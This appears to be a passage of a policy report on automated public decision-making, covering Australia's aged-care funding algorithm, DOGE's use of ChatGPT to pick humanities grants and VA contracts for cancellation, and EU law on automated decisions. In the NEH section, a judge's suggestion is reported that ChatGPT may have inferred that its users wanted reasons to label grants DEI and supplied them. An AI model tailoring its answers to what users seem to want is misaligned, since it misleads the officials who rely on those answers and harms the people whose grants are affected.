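The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were fit for that purpose, but did not review the model. Its opinion mainly concerned a classification that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them, and it called such a trial period prudent for any system meant to set funding. It called the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration" and a limitation of its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that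 person. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility people kept.

The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (under about 660 people) took each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. Toileting, psychological health and cognition are all among the compounding factors in the Rules. Later data may have filled these gaps, since the department also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

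The plan to remove the override was older than most assessors knew. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the decision dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The new single workforce of assessors started on 9 December 2024, according to National Seniors Australia's *New aged care assessment system starts*, and HelloCare reports that official guidance from May 2025 still let them accept or adjust a result. Yet the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025*, issued in April 2025, already included section 81-10, which now holds the funding bands.

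Lynda Henderson, a consultant who worked on the tool's design, regards the finished system as a betrayal of what her working group intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

The department announced the change to assessment organisations on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect. Under the revised manual, assessors could override the result only to recommend a short-term pathway, transition care after a hospital stay, or residential care. If they recommended ongoing home support, they had to accept the algorithm's level. They could not make an exception for First Nations people, although the department encouraged them to use culturally appropriate tests.

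### Why section 81-10 leaves no room

The department based this instruction on section 81-10 of the Rules. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), a senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected that the section does not mention overrides. Scarr also said there had been no suggestion, when the committee considered the Rules, that guidelines would forbid overrides.

The section does not mention overrides, but it can still rule them out. After the assessor's interview, an official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision under section 78 of the Act and must follow the criteria in the Rules. The bands cover every possible combination of scores and assign exactly one level to each. A delegate who chose level 4 for someone in the level 3 band would therefore depart from the law as well as from the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about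 federal agencies and criticised much of the system, also concluded that assessors have no authority under current law to substitute their own decision.

The legal basis of the third layer is less clear. For residential care, the Rules require the department to derive its test of when compounding factors are significant from a named University of Wollongong study. For home support, the Rules list the factors but name no study. According to an internal email of 19 October 2025, the regression equations were not in the Rules. The department told assessors that it would regularly review and update the algorithm, and it can apparently revise this part without amending the Rules. Section 81-10 therefore gives legal force to the result of a calculation that was not in the text before Parliament.

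### Overrides as a matter of contract

The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted exceptions. Anyone who uses it has to enter a reason. From 1 November, the department planned to monitor its use regularly and raise any use outside the guidance with the assessors' employers as part of contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted.

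These employers have a strong interest in complying. According to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*, the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts in December 2024. An assessor who overrides a level now risks causing trouble for their employer as well as creating extra work.

ICE treated overrides as a sign that its tool needed adjusting, but the Australian department treats them as a sign that an assessor needs guidance. A low override rate since November 2025 therefore shows only that assessors are obeying the instruction. Any records from the period when assessors could still adjust results would be more informative, because they could show how often assessors disagreed with the results, whether they thought them too high or too low, and for which kinds of patient.

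Assessors still influence the level through the answers they enter. An assessor who thinks a result is too low could reconsider a borderline answer, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did, and a count of overrides would not include it. If somebody finds an error, the delegate has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. Assessors also prepare the support plan and help decide on certain services, within the limits set by the algorithm's result.

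### Consistency and limited money

The department argues that a fixed result gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding. It adds that public money for aged care is limited and that standard decisions share it out fairly. Labor senator Anita Green also cited fairness in opposing the return of the override, telling the Senate that "unfettered discretion" for assessors could undermine it and slow access to care.

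Individual judgment can lead to unequal treatment, as it did among the Dutch student-grant officers, and it can become expensive if assessors mostly use it to be generous. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* gives a figure of more than 390,000 people with ongoing packages on 30 June 2026. If assessors raised one in twenty of them by one level, the extra budgets would total between about A$103 million and A$390 million a year. If total funding is fixed, that much less would be left for the more than 106,000 people still waiting.

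However, Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, said in Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed the limited capacity of care providers. If Rae is right, a higher level might give some people a budget they could not use because no provider had staff available. That would be a reason to recruit staff or adjust the queue, but it does not show that the government could not afford an assessor's correction.

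The consistency argument also depends on assessors scoring the same person in the same way. The Ombudsman found that the department had neither ensured that assessment organisations met their contractual quality controls nor checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. With a three-level jump at one cut-off, small differences in how assessors score can produce large differences in funding, even though the formula is the same for everyone.

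Scoring could be perfectly consistent and still assign the wrong levels. If the equations give too little weight to an illness, they do so for every patient with it, and assessors may not adjust the level to compensate.

### What complaints and reviews reveal about errors

Older people and their registered supporters can ask the department to reconsider a level within 28 days of receiving the decision. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by the opposition politician David Batt, officials told a Senate committee that the department had received 989 requests for review in the five months from 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly average rose from about 14 requests to almost 200.

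The increase shows that far more people are dissatisfied, but the move to a new scheme and publicity about the algorithm may account for some of it. Removing the override would also produce more requests by itself, because assessors can no longer settle disagreements before the decision goes out.

An Aged Care Guide article from mid-2026, when a bill to restore the override was before the Senate, gives the outcomes of 541 requests.

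| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a reason to complain. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds delegates, the changed decisions may also reflect mistakes in the answers rather than in the formula. For the same reason, an affirmed decision may show only that somebody applied the bands correctly, not that the result was clinically right. The many withdrawals are hard to interpret, because people may have obtained a new assessment or given up.

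Other evidence comes from groups with direct experience of the system. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by a motor neurone disease charity, refers to hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocates. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These complaints and examples can identify patients whom the tool handles badly, but they are not a random sample, and providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets.

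According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, better evidence would come from assessing many people, recording the care they needed, and then checking whether the services they received led to good outcomes. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The analysis also warns that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. Some errors could instead cancel out, so the department would have to measure the combined error, ideally by having two assessors score the same people independently.

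### The Ombudsman and the lessons of Robodebt

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Anderson's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

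Anderson wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent.

The report measured the system against the recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used automated calculations to demand welfare debts that many people did not owe. EconoTimes reports that the department had failed to comply with two of them:

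- People affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and the public should have access to the business rules and algorithms.
- A body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

Department staff had discussed the first of these a year earlier, in the email of 19 October 2025, which noted that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Anderson said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". Both descriptions can be accurate, because regression equations are easy to inspect, but only for people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce an assessment result.

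The department's main evidence that it had tested the system was the pilot of 22,000 assessments, along with the later 200,000. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and found that government statements had given the impression that this work covered the current model. This helps explain why the department could cite a large trial while critics, relying on evidence to a Senate committee, said the algorithm had never been trialled. The pilot supplied data for building the classification, but the department did not use it to test the finished rules with assessors who could not depart from them.

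Anderson found serious faults in the system's legal design, transparency and supervision, but he did not test whether the algorithm's levels were clinically correct, and the rate of wrong results remains unknown. Orange City Life reports that he thought many outcomes were inappropriate, a judgment he based on complaints and the evidence around them rather than a clinical sample. His ten recommendations included an independent review.

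### Restoring the override, or allowing exceptions

Parliament had been arguing about the override for months when Anderson reported. The government was running a "rapid review" of the priority system in June 2026, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that the review would not cover human oversight. Opposition senator Anne Ruston then introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July with support from the Greens and the independent David Pocock, who co-sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026).

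On the same day, Rae promised a new form of human oversight that the government would design itself (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In August, Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority. A Senate committee examining Support at Home has also called for an immediate change in the law. According to Head Topics, one of the 19 recommendations in its interim report was to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment.

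The proposals differ over who may change a result and when.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated the person's needs or priority |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
| Government's planned route | The System Governor, the office to which the Act assigns these decisions | "Extenuating circumstances", after somebody refers the case |

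The bill would let assessors raise results but not lower them, much as Spanish police can with a woman's VioGén level. This would protect people from scores that are too low, but every override would add to spending or to the queue. The Ombudsman's test could in principle also apply to results that are too high. The department only "noted" that recommendation and pointed to its own, narrower process for complex cases.

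The government expects its route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that sending cases to the department would be enough. Referral to someone more senior can change decisions, as in Allegheny County, where supervisors regularly approved overrides. In Australia, much will depend on how the department defines exceptional circumstances and whether assessors' employers feel free to refer cases. If the department counts referrals as it has counted overrides, assessors may hesitate to refer cases.

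The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, and plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. Nobody will know whether assessors were mainly correcting the tool's mistakes or introducing new ones until the reviewers compare its levels with independent clinical judgments of the same people.

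## Language models used to select US government grants and contracts for cancellation

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created to cut federal spending, used language models to select grants and contracts for cancellation. They gave a model a description or document and a short written instruction, called a prompt, and the model returned a category. An Australian assessor who thinks a funding level is wrong can look up the bands that produced it, but DOGE's method had no bands or weights.

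DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives, museums and public education, is unusually well documented because a lawsuit forced the government to produce the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Reporters reconstructed a second case, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), from the program's code and from interviews.

### One question about 1,162 grants

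Expert panels, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and an outside council normally review an application before the agency's chair decides. The agency rarely cancels a grant. An official with about two decades at the NEH could recall only a couple of cancellations, all involving recipients who had broken the terms, according to the federal court ruling on the case (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

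In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the orders did not define DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 with the subjects in the orders as high, medium, low or "not applicable", but this review did not cancel any grants.

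Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders on 12 March and received the staff ratings the next day. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), another plaintiff. For each, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", include a brief explanation, and be less than 120 characters long. Fox gave ChatGPT only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet, not the application or the experts'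 reviews. He did not define DEI and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

According to ACLS, he simply entered all the staff-flagged grants as involving DEI, whether they were rated "low" or "high".

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 2 April Fox sent most of the cancellation notices. The version quoted in the ruling said that the grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities". It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients had no way of knowing there was a label to dispute.

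DOGE's final lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were marked as DEI.

### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

Many of the answers are hard to connect with any usual meaning of the term.

| Project | Reason for answering "Yes" |
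|---|---|
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| A new edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It describes the industry's influence on officials |

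The answer about plastics is almost 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit. It also contains the phrase "this description", which the fullest recorded version of the prompt prohibited. Either ChatGPT did not follow the prompt or Fox used more than one wording, so the grants did not all go through the same procedure.

The wording of Fox's question may explain why ChatGPT classified grants as DEI. Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI, and nearly any project that shares culture with the public relates to inclusion a little. The law that created the agency also tells it to pay particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions, so applicants had reason to stress inclusion, in language that could later count against their grants. McMahon suggests a more complicated explanation, which nobody tested, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that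 its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them.

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the project recognised their contributions. It answered "No" for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, on the ground that the project "focuses on veterans". The main difference between the two projects seems to have been the veterans' ethnicity.

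### How a prompt differs from a risk score

Researchers can often check a bail score's prediction against later events, such as a missed court date, but no later event can show whether a grant "relates at all to DEI." The closest equivalent to validation would be to define the phrase in writing, have several people who know the field apply the definition to a sample of grants, and compare their answers with the model's. This would show whether the model applies the definition as they do, but not whether the definition is good.

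NEH staff had already rated the same grants, so their ratings could be compared with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for some grants that staff had rated "not applicable". An agency testing its tool would have examined a sample of these disagreements to find out which rating was right. Fox used them to add grants to the list, and testified that the aim of this stage was to find more grants to terminate.

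The prompt also set the cut-off between "Yes" and "No", the only answers ChatGPT gave Fox. The words "at all" put the cut-off close to the lowest possible point. To move it, he would have had to rewrite the question and submit every description again.

Suppose a county library has a grant for this invented project:

> The library will digitise 400 letters written by immigrant copper miners between 1890 and 1920 and publish them online with free lesson plans for rural schools.

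Two officials might put the president's order into words differently.

| Question | Answer the wording favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does this project relate at all to DEI? | Yes | It concerns immigrants and widens access for rural schools |
| Is the main purpose of this project to promote preferential treatment by race, ethnicity or sex? Historical research about a group does not count. | No | It preserves and publishes historical records |

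A careful person would probably give the same two answers, so the difference is not an error by the model. Only the answer to the first question leads to cancellation. If the two wordings gave different answers for one grant in ten, the choice between them would change the label on about 116 of the 1,162 grants. A similar change to a published rule would be a visible policy change, but an employee can reword a prompt in seconds without telling anyone.

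A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, as happened when researchers asked models to rank homeless households in St. Louis. An agency can measure both kinds of variation before it acts by submitting each description several times under several reasonable wordings. A person could then read the full application wherever the answer changes. This would catch unstable answers but miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

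### Whether people made the decisions

The government argued that McDonald made the final decisions, and he testified that he did. Emails from the time contradict this. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant if its "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. He recommended letting such projects continue but added, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

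Fox prepared the list of grants to cancel. DOGE staff also wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. When lawyers later asked McDonald why particular grants had survived, he could not explain. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's name was a "fig leaf".

Fox also described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", which implies that he and Cavanaugh made the decisions themselves. Cavanaugh said they read the descriptions in the spreadsheet. But neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared after reviewing ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it.

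As far as anyone could show, the adherence rate for ChatGPT's "Yes" answers was 100%. But Fox defended some of ChatGPT's answers under oath. He agreed, for instance, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". He had also searched for words about race and sexuality before using ChatGPT, so he may have agreed with many of its answers without needing to be persuaded.

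The final lists suggest that many of the grants would have been cancelled anyway. The table below assumes that none of the surviving grants were marked as DEI, because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep.

| Label | On the lists to cancel | Kept | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as DEI, by staff ratings or ChatGPT | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
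| Not marked | About 420 | About 40 | About 91% |

A "No" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant from cancellation. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and suggested that the government could take back the unspent money. DOGE later made clear that it wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI.

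If DOGE had spared marked grants at the same rate as unmarked ones, about 90 more would have survived. This estimate is rough, because the surviving projects were mostly of one kind and the marked grants may have been less likely to be spared even without the label. It also assumes that DOGE would have targeted the other grants anyway. On these figures, ChatGPT's answers probably changed the outcome for relatively few grants. But they gave Fox and Cavanaugh a written reason for each grant, quickly enough for two people without expertise to get through some 1,500 grants in three weeks.

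Two officials chose the aim, wrote the question and wanted the result, so in that sense people did decide. But the evidence does not show that they checked each of ChatGPT's answers.

### What the court found

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. She also held that cancelling them because of the views they seemed to express, or because they came from the previous administration, violated the First Amendment, and that using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to select grants for cancellation violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

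The government defended the cuts as lawful steps to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). It also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that the government makes AI classifications its own when it adopts them in official decisions.

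The judge also held that it did not matter whether a label was correct. DOGE cancelled a whaling museum's grant because it perceived a connection with DEI, so the museum did not have to prove that whaling history is unrelated to DEI. This approach is useful because nobody had defined "relates at all to DEI", and deciding what it meant for more than a thousand grants might have been impractical for a court.

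The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government must withdraw the letters, but the order does not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The plaintiffs might never have learned about the prompt if the judge had not earlier ordered fuller disclosure. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them dealt with generative AI. After the order, it produced about 3,700 more. The saved spreadsheets were essential evidence because ChatGPT could have answered the same question differently a year later.

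### Veterans' contracts: a list with "munchable" at the top

DOGE used a language model to sort contracts at the VA, which provides health care to veterans, and help people decide which ones to examine for cancellation. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who built the tool, had no experience in government or health care. He had the model label contracts "munchable" if the VA could do without them.

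The model read the contract documents, which were often out of date. emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*, a commentary on the investigation, points out that Lavingia could have looked up the purpose and cost of each contract in a public spending database. The model also made up the size of some contracts. A reviewer can correct this factual error from the database, unlike a dispute about what counts as DEI.

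ProPublica reported that Lavingia told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", a criterion that was harder to check. In the opening of the prompt, which ProPublica published with expert comments, he told the model to identify who each contract was with, what it supplied and who benefited. He made an exception for medical records systems and other health care IT that directly supported patient care.

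The model marked a contract for internet service as "munchable". This is defensible on a strict reading of "directly", because an internet connection does not treat anyone, but the VA cannot work without one. The wording of both Fox's and Lavingia's questions put more items up for cancellation. The phrase "at all" in Fox's question made it easy for a humanities grant to count as DEI, and "directly" in Lavingia's made it hard for a VA contract to count as patient care.

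Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave the list to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". This left more room for correction than at the NEH, where the person who made the list also sent the notices. However, many people inside the VA said they could not see who made the final decisions. Even if Lavingia's statement is true, it does not show how carefully anyone looked at a contract before ending it.

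Contracts labeled "munchable" were not always canceled, so the reporters had to check them individually. They searched public contracting websites to find out whether and when a contract had ended, then tried to speak to people who knew the work, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

The order of the list could influence decisions even if every reviewer was conscientious. Reviewers who start at the top, with the contracts the model marked, may run out of time before they reach wasteful ones further down. To measure the label's effect, the VA could have given some reviewers a random sample of contracts in random order, without labels, and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who saw the list.

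Lavingia accepted that the tool had made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Lawmakers questioned the VA about its use of AI, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said the technology had promise but "has to be used thoughtfully".

Lavingia used a cheap model that was already outdated in 2025. A current one would probably invent fewer contract values and handle long documents better. Someone at the VA would still have to decide whether internet service counts as patient care. The department could have settled such questions by having the staff who run its hospitals write the definition and work through a few dozen borderline contracts before anyone gave the model the rest.

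## When the law treats a score as a decision or a rule

DOGE's staff could not name any grant they had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. Courts usually face less extreme cases, where an official signs each decision and sometimes departs from the advice. European data protection law restricts decisions that computers make about people, so European courts have to determine when a score itself counts as the decision. In the United States, a federal agency must usually consult the public before it adopts a binding rule, and the dispute is whether software can be such a rule.

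A hypothetical case makes these laws easier to compare. An official works in a benefits office where a program scores claims and recommends whether to pay them. Each month, the program makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 to pay and 100 to refuse. The official accepts 980 of the recommendations (98%) and spends two minutes on each.

The 98% agreement rate could reflect different levels of deference to the program. Under the adherence formula, an official who would have agreed with the program in 97% of cases anyway gives way in a third of the remaining cases, while one who would have agreed in only 80% gives way in nine tenths of them. It also matters which 20 recommendations the official rejects.

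| The 20 overrides | Recommendations to pay that the official follows | Recommendations to refuse that the official follows |
|---|---|---|
| All turn a refusal into a payment | 900 of 900 (100%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All turn a payment into a refusal | 880 of 900 (98%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

The chance that the official will step in for a claimant with a bad score is one in five in the first row and zero in the second.

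### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies only when there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seemed to let organisations avoid the article by adding the token human step that Green warned about. The Court of Justice of the EU made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

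SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which it calculates statistically by comparing a person with others who have similar characteristics. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

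The Court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly to include any act that significantly affects a person, as a credit score can. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To find that the score had a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Article 22 therefore applies to the score when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

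The Court supported this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give that information, and the bank could not give it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The Court did not say how strongly a third party has to draw on a score. The Wiesbaden court's question already stated that the third party draws strongly on it, and the facts it reported were clear enough that the Court did not need a more precise test. "In almost all cases" describes how often decisions about people with low scores matched the score, which does not show how often the decision-maker deferred to it. A bank that knows little about an applicant beyond the score is probably deferring to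 it, but a caseworker who has interviewed the claimant may have reached the same view independently.

The second row of the table is close to the facts in SCHUFA, because the benefits official follows every recommendation to refuse. The first row is harder, since the official approves a fifth of the claimants whom the program would turn down. The two minutes are then important evidence. They may be enough to check a date of birth or a missing signature, but an official who is supposed to weigh a long medical file in that time has probably relied on the score. A court would also want to know what the official can see besides the score and what happens after an override. Evidence of this kind about counsellors decided the outcome of the Austrian employment litigation.

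### What the judgment means for public bodies

A public body often calculates a score and uses it in the same office. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker there, because the office that refuses the benefit can also explain the score. The argument applies fully when a vendor or a central ministry supplies scores to local offices that do not know the formula. The Court's broad reading of "decision" covers both arrangements, however, and the Court used the gap only as further support for that reading.

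If a score is a decision under Article 22, the GDPR prohibits it in principle, and the Court added that the person affected does not need to invoke the prohibition. This matters in public administration because claimants may not know that a score exists. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office will seldom have a contract with a claimant, and consent means little when claimants could lose their income by refusing. Most agencies will therefore need a law that authorises the decision and provides those safeguards.

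According to the Court, that law must provide safeguards that include sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the rights to obtain human intervention, put one's case and challenge the result. Further limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law on credit scoring because the law regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

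The judgment therefore pushes governments to legislate for influential scores but does not force them to stop scoring. A statute can make a score more binding as well as more accountable. If an EU country adopted rules like Australia's Aged Care Rules, which tie a funding level to each combination of scores, the legal authorisation would be clear. But a rule that nobody could depart from, even after a complaint, would be hard to reconcile with the right to human intervention.

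Police scores mostly fall outside Article 22, because a separate directive governs personal data that the police and other authorities process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A Spanish woman who wanted to challenge her VioGén level would probably have to start with that directive and the Spanish law that implements it.

### A right to an explanation

A practical difficulty with the right to information about the logic of a decision is that an agency could comply by sending a claimant a page of equations. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

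The agency told CK it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered the obligation met even though the agency had provided nothing more. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

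The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The Austrian employment service, for example, could have told a job seeker that she would have been in the high group without her care duties. She would then know which facts to check and have something to argue about, but she would not know whether the weight for care duties is justified or whether the agency used the published formula in her case.

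Because CK had received conflicting information, the Court required the agency to explain any difference between the result it had reported to her and the one it had sent to the phone company. If the agency claims that the necessary details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

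Both judgments depend on the same threshold. The Court derived this right to an explanation from the rules on automated decisions, so a claimant at the benefits office may first have to show that the official draws strongly on the score. The office holds nearly all the evidence of this. A claimant sees only their own refusal and cannot know that the official also approved the other 99 refusals.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

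In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. This could change who has to justify what, because under a prohibition the agency must find an exception before it uses the score.

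The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise had apparently dropped those changes. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described the article as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions except under specific conditions. It kept a clarification that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders and phone companies much more than public bodies, which mostly depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

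The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until any amendments take effect, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

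### Human oversight in the AI Act and the UK's reform

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates more directly how officials work with AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

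Article 22 can apply to tools that these duties do not cover. The AI Act applies to AI systems, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. A simple points table might therefore fall outside the Act, even though a score from it could still be an automated decision under the GDPR.

The oversight duties have also been delayed. The deadlines originally fell in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler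 data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

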